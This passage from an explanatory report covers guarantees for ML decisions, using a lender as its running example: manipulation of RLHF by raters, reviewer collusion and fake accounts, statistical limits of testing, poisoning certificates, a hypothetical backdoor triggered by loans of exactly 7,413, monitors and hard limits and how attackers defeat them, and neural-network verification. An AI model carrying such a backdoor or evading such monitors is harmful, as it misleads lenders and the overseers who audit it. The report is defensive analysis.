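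They do find a limit on how much a person can gain by misreporting, which holds with high probability when many people's views on at least five questions are drawn independently from the same smooth distribution. If opinions are spread equally in all directions, the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows. The limit is weaker if opinions are polarised on one question, and weaker still if people also care most about that question. People then do best by exaggerating their position on it, which makes the reports look even more polarised. Rescaling the questions before taking the median could remove the incentive to exaggerate, but finding the right scale is an open problem.

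### Language models trained on human preferences

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Voting over shards can certify that changing a few preference records won't alter a reply, but it gives raters no reason to be honest.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one rater can steer the result. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on friendliness. A's total value to the two raters is 1, and B's is 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as he likes brevity, he cancels out the other rater's preference for friendliness. A's total falls to 0.5, B's stays at 0.75, and the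 first rater gets the answer he prefers. In the worst case, a single rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating about a feature that nobody cares about.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces a similar incentive to how standard training implicitly combines raters' choices. This training works like a Borda count, in which an option gets a point for every rival ranked below it, so a rater can help their favorite by ranking a strong rival last.

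Making RLHF fully strategyproof can greatly reduce how well the resulting model satisfies its raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. They treat the possible models as options in a vote and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. With ten raters, a method that follows one of them may give the other nine almost nothing they want. If the method chooses between two fixed options, both may be bad for everyone.

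Their own algorithm gets around this limit by adding an assumption and allowing a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and picks the model that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater who lies can gain at most

constant × κ × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible models poorly. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain. The price of using more raters is steep. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the error that comes from using medians instead of averages, but each rater must make about 16 times as many comparisons to keep the estimation error from growing.

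The added assumption is that training can adjust every feature independently, for example making answers friendlier without making them longer. That seems doubtful for real language models. A developer also can't calculate a numerical guarantee from the formula, because it contains an unspecified constant.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), people vote on each question the model will face. Every question has two answers, so a majority vote is strategyproof as long as each person's overall satisfaction is the sum of their satisfaction with each answer. Raters can't gain by exaggerating, because only the direction of each vote counts. For the same reason, 51 people with a slight preference can outvote 49 who care a great deal. The method also takes people's reported preferences as given rather than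 estimating them from noisy comparisons.

Sometimes the truth comes out later, as when road sensors confirm or rule out traffic jams that drivers have reported. For this case, Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give more weight to drivers who have been accurate, and they prove that this gives drivers who want influence a reason to report honestly. The method's total loss compared with always following the best driver grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round falls tenfold between round 100 and round 10,000. With the median, the average loss need not shrink. A lender could weight its loan officers' forecasts in the same way, but it would have to wait a year or more for each repayment result.

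Honest raters may also have no settled opinion to report, and a strategyproof rule can't fix that. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### Collusion and extra accounts

Strategyproofness means that one person can't gain by lying alone. The median also resists lying by groups. To raise the median m, a group needs at least one member whose view is at or below m to report something above m, which leaves that member with a worse result. The group can still succeed if the others pay that member. Extra accounts are a more serious problem, because a person who controls several reports can coordinate them without anyone else's agreement.

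| Rule | A group lies together | One person opens extra accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | No member gains unless another loses | Two extra reports of 9% turn 2, 4, 9 into 2, 4, 9, 9, 9, and the median becomes 9% |
| Regression by weighted absolute error | As for the median | No protection, though each account needs a plausible public record |
| One rater picked at random | A member with two equally good classifiers can help another for free | With 100 raters, nine extra accounts raise one person's chance of deciding from 1% to about 9% |
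| Geometric median | A minority can shift the result, but not without limit | No limit once one person controls half the accounts |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' medians | The proof covers one rater at a time | Half the accounts are enough to set every median |
| VCG payments | Can fail completely | Can fail completely |

In the supplier vote, VCG fails if the two branches that prefer A each claim it is worth 100,000. A wins, and neither branch pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have been enough for A to win. A single branch with two accounts could do the same.

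Peer prediction weakens more gradually. In an example with eight reporters, *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) finds that the penalty for a group shifting its reports together shrinks as the group grows and disappears only when all eight take part. Someone who controls all eight accounts therefore faces no penalty. Weighting by accuracy has a different weakness. New drivers in Hao and Duan's method start with full weight, so a driver who has lost influence by lying could come back under another name.

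*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that under one RLHF method, if a group makes up a share w of the raters, lying can't raise the chance that the model gives the group's favourite answer above (w + 1)/2. For a tenth of the raters, that limit is 55%, which is weak. If the group uses fake accounts to raise its share to 40%, the limit rises to 70%.

### Assigning reviewers at random

Scientific conferences have had to deal with both problems. Thousands of researchers review each other's papers, and software assigns reviewers based on their past work and their bids for the papers they would like to review. Some researchers collude by bidding for each other's papers and then praising them.

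Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, simulated dishonest bids for papers to review, using data from ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference. Under standard assignment, the reviewer whose work was the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding, but could guarantee getting it by bidding dishonestly. Even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

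One solution is to cap the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. An algorithm chooses the probabilities that give the highest expected total match score under the cap, then draws an assignment with exactly those probabilities. Dishonest bids can change how well a reviewer appears to match a paper, but they can't raise the probability above the cap. With a cap of 50%, the assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible total match score.

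*Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) showed that colluders can get assigned a chosen paper without bidding on it, by exploiting the software that compares reviewers' past papers with new submissions. The cap also covers this form of cheating, which Jecmen and colleagues did not simulate, because it too changes only the apparent match between reviewer and paper.

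But the cap applies to each reviewer separately. If a paper has three reviewers and six colluders each have a 50% chance of getting it, they take all three places every time. The organisers can forbid two reviewers from the same institution on one paper, but this only works for connections they know about. In a test with random groups of 15, the restriction did not reduce match quality any further. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) proposes algorithms to find hidden groups, but tests them on simulated cheating because nobody has a reliable list of real cases.

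Fake identities get around these limits. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at OpenReview, a platform that runs reviewing for many conferences, found 94 fake reviewer profiles. Researchers had created them with other people's names and publication records so that they could review their own papers, and some had several profiles. All 94 had passed an email check, and 92 used addresses from reputable universities, many of which let members create extra addresses under other names. Shah and colleagues recommend checking that a reviewer's earlier papers came from the same account, and having established researchers vouch for newcomers.

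A lender can more easily stop one person from using several accounts, because it can link each loan officer's account to the payroll. If it sends each application to one of 20 officers at random, a broker with one friend among them gets that friend 5% of the time. A company that collects ratings from the public has no payroll to check, so before it relies on any of these guarantees, it should limit how many accounts one person can open.

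## Setting a reliability target and checking whether the evidence reaches it

A lender that limits its brokers, certifies its votes and corrects its cut-off still has to decide whether the system is reliable enough for decisions in which a family can lose its home. It needs to set a target, which is the highest rate of harmful failures it will accept, and work out roughly how much evidence would show that the system meets that target.

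### From tolerable harm to a rate

Aviation engineers start from the number of accidents they can tolerate. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, failures of all the systems on an aircraft should together cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion flight hours.

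The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for airliners, allows less serious failures to happen more often. A failure that might injure passengers may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that could kill a small number of them once in 10 million, and one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, once in a billion. Even at the strictest rate, the chance that such a failure ever happens in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 10%, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

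IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, sets four levels of reliability. At the strictest level, equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Equipment that works continuously may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours. Each lower level allows ten times as many failures as the one above it.

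A lender can work out its own target in the same way, once it has defined a failure. It could count any decision that a careful loan officer with all the original documents would not have made. A default should not count in itself, because sound borrowers can lose their jobs. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 20,000 decisions a year are about refinancing family homes, and it will tolerate one failure among those in ten years, or one in 20,000. If it divides that equally among five sources of failure (poisoned records, gamed applications, software faults, typing errors and a badly fitted model), poisoning may cause one failure in 100,000 decisions. With a single malicious record among the lender's 50,000, Kearns and Li's floor is already twice that rate.

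### The rule of three

If every decision has the same chance p of being a failure, a random sample of n decisions contains no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, therefore,

failure rate < 3/n, with 95% confidence

If auditors recheck 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no failures, the lender can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. This means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, no more than one such audit in 20 would find no failures. One failure in the sample raises the limit to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

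A failure rate of 0.1% would still allow 20 failures a year across all the lender's decisions. To show that refinancing meets its target of one in 20,000, the auditors would need 60,000 checks without a failure, which is 30 years of refinancing applications. The lender can't combine audits from different years, because it retrains annually and each audit tests a different model. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with software repairs, where a repair can introduce a new fault and only a long run without failures restores confidence in the program. Even if the auditors checked all 2,000 refinancing decisions that one year's model made and found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.15%, which is 30 times the target.

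In aviation, showing a failure rate of one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 342,000 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 would have to fly for about 342 years.

### Why testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini argued that no amount of cleverer statistics would close this gap, since the problem is a shortage of evidence. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it survives a further time t is then

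t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 perfect hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of lasting a million.

Finding and repairing faults doesn't bring a system to its reliability target much faster, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, after the fortieth failure the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after the 130th it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

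Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a program whose chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as its programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach aviation's target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

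Their calculation gives a much shorter test for a system that receives few inputs and processes them quickly, which matters to a lender. A flight computer takes so long to test because it handles perhaps ten inputs a second, so each input must be almost perfectly safe. A system that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second could complete the equivalent test in 16 days. A credit model is closer to the second kind. It can score a million invented applications overnight, but someone still has to work out what the right decisions would have been. At 20 minutes each, 60,000 checks would take a loan officer about 12 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests generally feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the testing equipment and its answer key could be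 trusted.

### Prior evidence and redundancy

One reply to the 1993 papers is that engineers always start with some opinion, because they know how a system was built and how similar ones have performed, but this knowledge helps less than it seems to. If a development method has succeeded on all eight past projects, and the observer had no earlier view of it, the chance of success on the ninth is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. An engineer who tests a program for only 1,000 hours can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours only by practically believing so before the test begins.

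Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that safety claims will continue to rely on expert judgment and want to treat the expert's doubt formally. That doubt often affects the estimated failure rate more than the claim itself does. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a model fails at most once in 100,000 decisions. If she knows nothing about how the model would behave in the 1% case where she is wrong, it might fail every time, so the most cautious estimate of the failure rate is just over 1%. More evidence about that case would improve the estimate far more than a stricter claim would.

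Experts also disagree about what good practice proves. IEC 61508 prescribes stricter methods at each higher level, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that its users still did not agree on how much reliability those methods deliver. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

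The other reply is redundancy. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and a majority vote decides, the system fails only when at least two fail together. If they fail independently, that happens about three times in a trillion inputs. Engineers assume independence for hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

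Testing can't confirm that versions fail independently. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and two failed together once in 10 million, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, report that the benefits of using different versions remain controversial. They make the more modest claim that it reduces the risk of ending up with one bad program. For a lender, two models that are each wrong on 1% of applications could both be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 1% of them. The figure will be nearer to 1% if the models learned from the same poisoned file or both read the same forged payslip.

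None of this sets a universal limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that readers attributed such a limit to them, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The achievable level depends on the system, and a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system are far easier to check than an air traffic control system. Regulators have also kept asking for higher reliability. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant had to fail at most once in 10 million demands, and the one for a later British reactor design at most once in a billion.

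### Random failures and chosen ones

The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble the sample, which is a strong assumption even without an attacker. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much less reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one setting to another.

An attacker can change the setting deliberately. Take the contractor who planted a backdoor for loans of exactly 7,413. If one in 100,000 honest applications is a weak one for that amount, an audit of 3,000 decisions has a 97% chance of containing none, and the lender reports a failure rate below 0.1%. The contractor then sells the number to 40 people, who make up 0.2% of the year's applicants and all get loans. The failure rate is now at least 0.2%, twice the limit the lender reported, even though the model hasn't changed and the auditors made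 no mistake.

An audit of live decisions counts attacks that have already happened, if the auditors recognise them, but it provides no evidence about an attacker who waits until the audit ends. Adding simulated attacks doesn't give a rate for attacks in general, because there is no population of future attacks to sample at random. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every choice the attacker could make within the budget.

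### Certificates on the same scale

Suppose the lender can certify 90% of its 20,000 decisions against 25 changed records. The other 2,000 have no proof but may still withstand the attack. If the lender runs its own attacks and reverses 60 of those decisions, the number an attacker could reverse is between 60 and 2,000, or between 0.3% and 10%. Only the upper figure is a guarantee, and it is 10,000 times the lender's allowance for poisoning.

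The lender doesn't need sampling to certify stability, because it can calculate a certificate for each application as it arrives. Certified accuracy also requires the decision to be right, so the lender has to measure it on past cases, and the rule of three applies again. If the decisions in all 3,000 test cases were right and certified, the lender could claim only that more than 99.9% of decisions in similar cases would be.

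The assumptions behind a certificate need a probability too. Littlewood and Strigini recommend cautiously counting the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. If the lender is 98% sure that nobody changed more than 25 records, it can't claim a failure rate below 2% by this method, however many decisions it certifies. Tighter control over who can edit the file may therefore lower the failure rate it can claim more than a better algorithm would.

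Certifying decisions one at a time also overstates how many of them one attack could change. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker tested their vote over 20 shards of preference data to see whether nine changed records could force a reply to begin with a particular harmful word. Taking each prompt separately, they could rule this out for 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the language model. When the same nine records had to work across a batch of 100 prompts, at least 93% of the prompts were safe. The batch figure is the relevant one for a target expressed as a rate, though it doesn't identify which prompts might fail.

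The table compares targets with the evidence. The lender's target is invented, and the test-based limits assume that nobody is attacking.

| Decision | Target | Best certified figure | Best test-based limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic failure condition on an airliner | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | Does not apply to conventional software, which has no training data | 1 in 2.9 million hours, after 1,000 aircraft fly non-stop for a year |
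| Lender's refinancing decisions | 1 in 20,000 from all causes, 1 in 100,000 from poisoning | On traffic signs, 29.4% of cases without proof at 15 changed images | 0.15%, after a clean audit of one year's 2,000 decisions |
| AI agent's choice of tool | For the operator to set | Up to 83% of calls without proof of a right and stable choice at a budget of about 0.5% of the data | About 33%, the error rate measured without an attack |

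The certified figure for traffic signs comes from averaged models with a run-off, and the certified figure for tools comes from a vote over 500 shards. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports the length of tasks that frontier agents complete 50% and 80% of the time, so even the stricter measure allows one failure in five.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

A model that isn't right often enough when it gives one answer may still be able to give a short list that nearly always contains the right answer. Conformal prediction can produce such a list for any model, and the proof makes no assumption about how the model works.

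For example, the lender sets aside 999 past loans that the model never trained on. For each loan, it records the score the model gave the actual outcome, repayment or default. It uses the hundredth lowest of these scores as a threshold. For a new application, it lists every outcome that scores at or above the threshold, so the list may contain repayment, default, both or neither. The score of the new applicant's true outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. It therefore has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold, so the list contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time. A poor model produces longer lists, but the 90% guarantee still holds.

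The 90% is an average over all applicants, so the lists could be wrong for everyone in a small group, such as harbour pilots. The proof also requires exchangeability, which means that the set-aside loans and the new one could swap places without changing any probabilities. Poisoning the set-aside loans breaks this. If a clerk replaces the 50 lowest-scoring loans with high-scoring ones, the threshold rises to what was the 150th lowest score, and coverage falls to about 85%. The clerk can also add low-scoring loans, which lowers the threshold until most lists contain both outcomes and are useless to the lender. Exchangeability also fails if applicants game the rule, or if the lender sets aside only approved loans, the only ones with a known outcome, and then applies the threshold to all applicants.

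Poisoned training data alone need not break the coverage guarantee. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, explain that a poisoned model is equally bad on the set-aside cases and the new ones, so the threshold already accounts for the damage. The guarantee can fail if an attacker knows which cases the lender has set aside and poisons the data so that the model does well on exactly those. Even when coverage holds on average, the attacker can still change individual lists.

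Their method makes individual lists hard to change. It trains models on separate shards and scores each answer by its share of the models' votes. It also splits the set-aside cases into parts, each with its own threshold and therefore its own list. With 22 parts and 90% coverage, an answer makes the final list if it appears on at least 18 of the 22 lists. One poisoned case affects only one part, so an answer that appears on all 22 lists stays on the final list if four cases are poisoned, but five could remove it.

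Scholten and Günnemann tested this on small photographs in ten categories, with 1,000 photographs set aside. The second column gives the share of final lists from which the attacker provably can't remove an answer.

| What the attacker poisons | Lists that cannot lose an answer | Coverage on clean data | Average answers per list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 set-aside cases | Over 93% | 90.2% | 0.94 |
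| 4 training cases | Over 34% | 90.7% | 3.18 |
| 3 of each | Over 31% | 92% | 3.41 |

Poisoned training data do more damage here because they can change both the thresholds and the new scores. The coverage theorem applies only to clean data, but the certificates imply a weaker guarantee under attack. In the first row, at least 83% of lists contain the right answer and can't lose it under attack. In the second row, the same reasoning guarantees only about 25%.

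High coverage also needs a lot of data. Each part must contain at least 1/α − 1 cases, where α is the share of lists that may miss the truth. That is nine cases for 90% coverage and 99,999 for 99.999%. The lender has half that many loans on file, which is too few for 99.999% coverage even if they are all kept in one part.

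## Limiting the harm from decisions that cannot be certified

The lender cannot certify every decision, so it needs a rule for handling the rest. The simplest rule is to compare each application's certified radius, the largest number of training records that can be changed with a guarantee that the decision stays the same, with the budget in the threat model. If the radius is at least as large as the budget, the system decides. Otherwise it abstains and a loan officer takes the case.

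### The load on human reviewers

If the system abstains on 10% of the lender's 20,000 applications a year, officers get 2,000 cases, or eight per working day. At an hour each, the lender needs just over one full-time officer. At 40%, officers get 8,000 cases, or 32 a day, and the lender needs nearly five officers. The higher figure is realistic, because in the voting tests on small photographs, the best method left 47% of cases without a proof of a correct answer that would stay the same if ten records changed. With a budget of 1,000 changed records, the rule would send every application to an officer, because a vote of 500 models can't certify that many changes. Assigning shards by broker would avoid this if the attacker is the haulage broker, but not if it is a clerk who can rewrite 1,000 records.

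Officers make mistakes too. If they get one in 100 of their refinancing cases wrong, then at 10% abstention their errors alone affect one in 1,000 refinancing decisions, 20 times the lender's target of one in 20,000. Certified decisions can also be wrong, because the certificate covers only stability. Officers should therefore also check a random sample of certified decisions, and every application from a group with few past records, such as the harbour pilots.

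### Flooding the queue

An attacker can use poison to cause abstentions even when he can't change a certified decision. Suppose an application has a radius of 40 on the clean file and the attacker's budget is 25 records. He can cut the winning side's lead by 50 votes, which leaves a radius of 15, below the budget, and sends the case to an officer. Only applications with a clean radius of at least 50, twice the budget, are sure to keep their certificates, so a lender that wants enough officers during an attack should count all the others as possible reviews.

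Flooding the queue with new applications is easier. A broker who knows roughly where the threshold lies can file 200 borderline applications in a week. If the officers can handle eight cases a day, those applications add 25 working days to the queue. Honest applicants wait, officers hurry, and a manager may be tempted to lower the required radius until the backlog clears. The lender can give each broker a separate queue, so that a flood mostly delays the broker's own clients. It should also decide in advance what happens to a case that waits too long. Automatic approval would reward the broker for flooding the queue, and automatic refusal could make a family lose its home. For refinancing, the lender could keep the existing loan terms until an officer reviews the case.

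### When reviewers agree with the machine

People who check a machine's recommendations tend to accept them, which psychologists call automation bias. Suppose a model's recommendation is wrong in ten of every 100 cases that an officer reviews. Working alone, she would get eight of those ten right. But she has learned that agreeing with the model is usually correct, so she corrects only three. Seven errors remain instead of two, and if an attacker chose which cases the model would get wrong, those seven may be the errors he wanted.

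The lender can reduce this by having officers record their own decision before they see the model's estimate. It can also mix in test cases with known answers and measure how often each officer catches a wrong recommendation. Officers also need the original documents, because a backdoor in the lender's language model could mislead them if they rely on its summary. A forged payslip will still mislead both the officer and the model unless somebody calls the employer.

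### Hard limits around the model

The lender can also prove a property of a simple program that every decision has to pass through, rather than of the model itself. For example, the program could add up each day's automatic approvals and send any loan that would take the total above 500,000 to an officer. Proving that the total never exceeds 500,000 involves only a few lines of code and requires no assumptions about the model, so the proof holds even if a clerk poisoned the file, a supplier planted an undetectable backdoor, or the model approves everybody.

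The proof assumes that no payment can bypass the program and that the attacker can't edit the limit. The limit also has to be tight enough to prevent large losses, and narrower rules give more useful bounds. For example, forty people who each use the 7,413 backdoor on the same day borrow 296,520 in total, which is within the limit. If the lender needs 90 working days to notice that such loans are defaulting, the guarantee allows losses of up to 45 million.

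| Rule | What it limits, whatever the training data | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 500,000 a day in automatic approvals | Total automatic lending each day | Forty backdoored loans of 7,413 |
| At most 50,000 a month in automatic approvals per broker | Each broker's automatic lending, or six such loans | A broker who registers under several names |
| No automatic refusal of home refinancing | Refusals that no officer has seen | An officer who follows a poisoned recommendation |
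| An AI agent can pay only approved accounts, up to 1,000 a day | Money sent to strangers | A payment to the wrong approved account |

A monitor goes further than a fixed limit because it examines each case and can override the model. For example, it might block any automatic approval that would leave the borrower paying more than half her income towards debts. The lender should write this rule by hand, since a monitor trained on the same 50,000 records could be corrupted by the same poisoned data. But the monitor relies on the income stated on the application, so applicants can still defeat it by gaming that figure. It also misses harm that builds up over many ordinary-looking decisions. For instance, a model could wrongly refuse small loans to hauliers, one at a time, without breaking any of these rules.

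### Collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance shows what engineers can prove about the model itself. ACAS Xu gives unmanned aircraft turning advice when another aircraft comes near. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. But the networks also give advice for every point between the table's entries, and 1.5 million simulated encounters can't rule out bad advice at one of those points.

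Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of these networks for whole ranges of inputs in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network receives the distance and direction of the intruder, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network has 300 nodes between its inputs and these scores. Each node passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero.

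If every node's state were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 nodes with two states each allow up to 2^300 combinations. The *Reluplex* algorithm avoids trying most of them. It searches for an input that violates the property and lets some nodes have inconsistent values, which it then repairs. It splits a node's two states into separate cases only after repairing that node five times. After it had split about 10% of the nodes, the limits on the remaining values often determined the states of all the others. If no branch of the search contains a violation, the property holds for every input in the range.

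| Property | Networks tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead, in two versions: never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
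| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

The team tested three further properties on one network each, and all three held. The violation in the last row confirmed a fault already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice. That may be reasonable, but it means the specification was wrong, and a proof can only show that a network satisfies the property as specified.

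These proofs apply to the finished network, so they hold regardless of the data used to train it. If poisoned data had made a network report "clear of conflict" for an intruder directly ahead, the search would have found an input that triggers the error. It would have missed a backdoor that violated none of the ten properties.

Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision. Each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, while a collision depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Their software used rounded arithmetic, and they say its checks for accumulated errors do not guarantee sound results. They tested resistance to small input changes at only five points. They also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so some networks will probably be too hard for any verifier to check, and a supplier could exploit this.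 Verification is compatible with Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors, because a verifier would presumably run out of time searching for one.

Some of these properties don't require a proof about the network. A few lines of code could enforce the last one in the table by checking the vertical separation and the previous advice, then replacing any forbidden answer. Choosing the replacement is hard because it must be safe in every situation where the code uses it.

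### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verification has become much faster since then. In an annual competition, programs have a limited time to prove that a network has a given property or find an input that violates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Three programs solved all 186 tasks on the collision-avoidance networks, with an average time limit of about two minutes per task. For the first property in the table, *Reluplex* had averaged more than two and a half hours for each network it verified.

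The difficulty of a proof depends on the property being proved, how the network was trained, and the network's size. The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allow changes to only one pixel. Sixty tasks used smaller image classifiers that their developers had trained specifically to make such proofs possible, and 36 of those tasks were chosen because they were slow or unsolved. The winner solved 38 of the 60. The text task used a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters. All of these tasks are much easier than proving such properties for the language model that reads the lender's bank statements.

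A small credit network is a more promising candidate. The lender could ask whether raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, can ever turn an approval into a refusal. The competition included similar questions, for example about networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. A credit model with 20 inputs could still be much harder to verify than a collision-avoidance network with five.

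Verifiers also make mistakes. In one competition, the judges marked one of the winner's answers wrong and 94 of the fourth-place program's. When two programs disagree, the judges accept a violation only if the program that claims it supplies a working example of it. If nobody finds one, a false proof can still earn points. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, and a lender that relies on a verifier should want such proofs too.

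Twelve of the tasks involved more than a single decision. Each combined a controller with equations for how the controlled system moves, and the goal was to determine whether the system would stay safe starting from any state that a small network had classified as safe. Three programs solved all 12, proving safety in six and finding violations in the other six. Collision avoidance lacked this kind of result, though these systems have only two to six variables and the proofs depend on the equations of motion being correct.

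### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and others proposed extending this approach to much more powerful systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system qualifies as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable
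- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For collision avoidance, the world model might describe how fast each aircraft can fly and turn, and the specification might require them to stay at least 150 metres apart. The verifier would then check every flight path the model allows.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that nobody can model the real world this well. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, no one could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, noting that researchers don't know what much of human RNA does. He thinks the modelling some proposals need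 is far beyond current science.

One reply, from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require, and where possible should allow for more than could really happen. A model of two aircraft, for example, can allow the other pilot any turn up to three degrees a second. A proof that covers all those turns doesn't depend on predicting which one the pilot will make. But the more the model allows for, the more cautious the advice has to be. If the model allows the other aircraft to turn instantly in any direction, there may be no advice that is provably safe.

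Another reply is that AI will make proofs much easier to produce. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, describes an automated process that extracted an algorithm from a neural network as ordinary code and then proved that it adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, but argues that governments should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as they ban drugs without them. The 2026 competition offers some further support. Developers used an AI coding agent to write the second-place program in two months, and it solved 3,108 tasks with no answer marked wrong. But Dickson's point about data still holds, because even a flawless proof about the wrong model of an aircraft or a borrower guarantees nothing about the real one.

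The objection is strongest for social systems. To prove that at most one refinancing decision in 20,000 wrongly makes a family lose its home, the lender would need a model of who will repay, how house prices will change and how applicants will respond to the rule. Any doubt about that model would limit the failure rate the lender could claim, however good the verifier is. A proof that the system never refuses refinancing without involving an officer needs only a model of the lender's software. That model is much easier to get right, but the proof covers less of what the family cares about. The usefulness of Guaranteed Safe AI will depend largely on how many important harms people can prevent with specifications that need only a model of the software.

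### The UK programme

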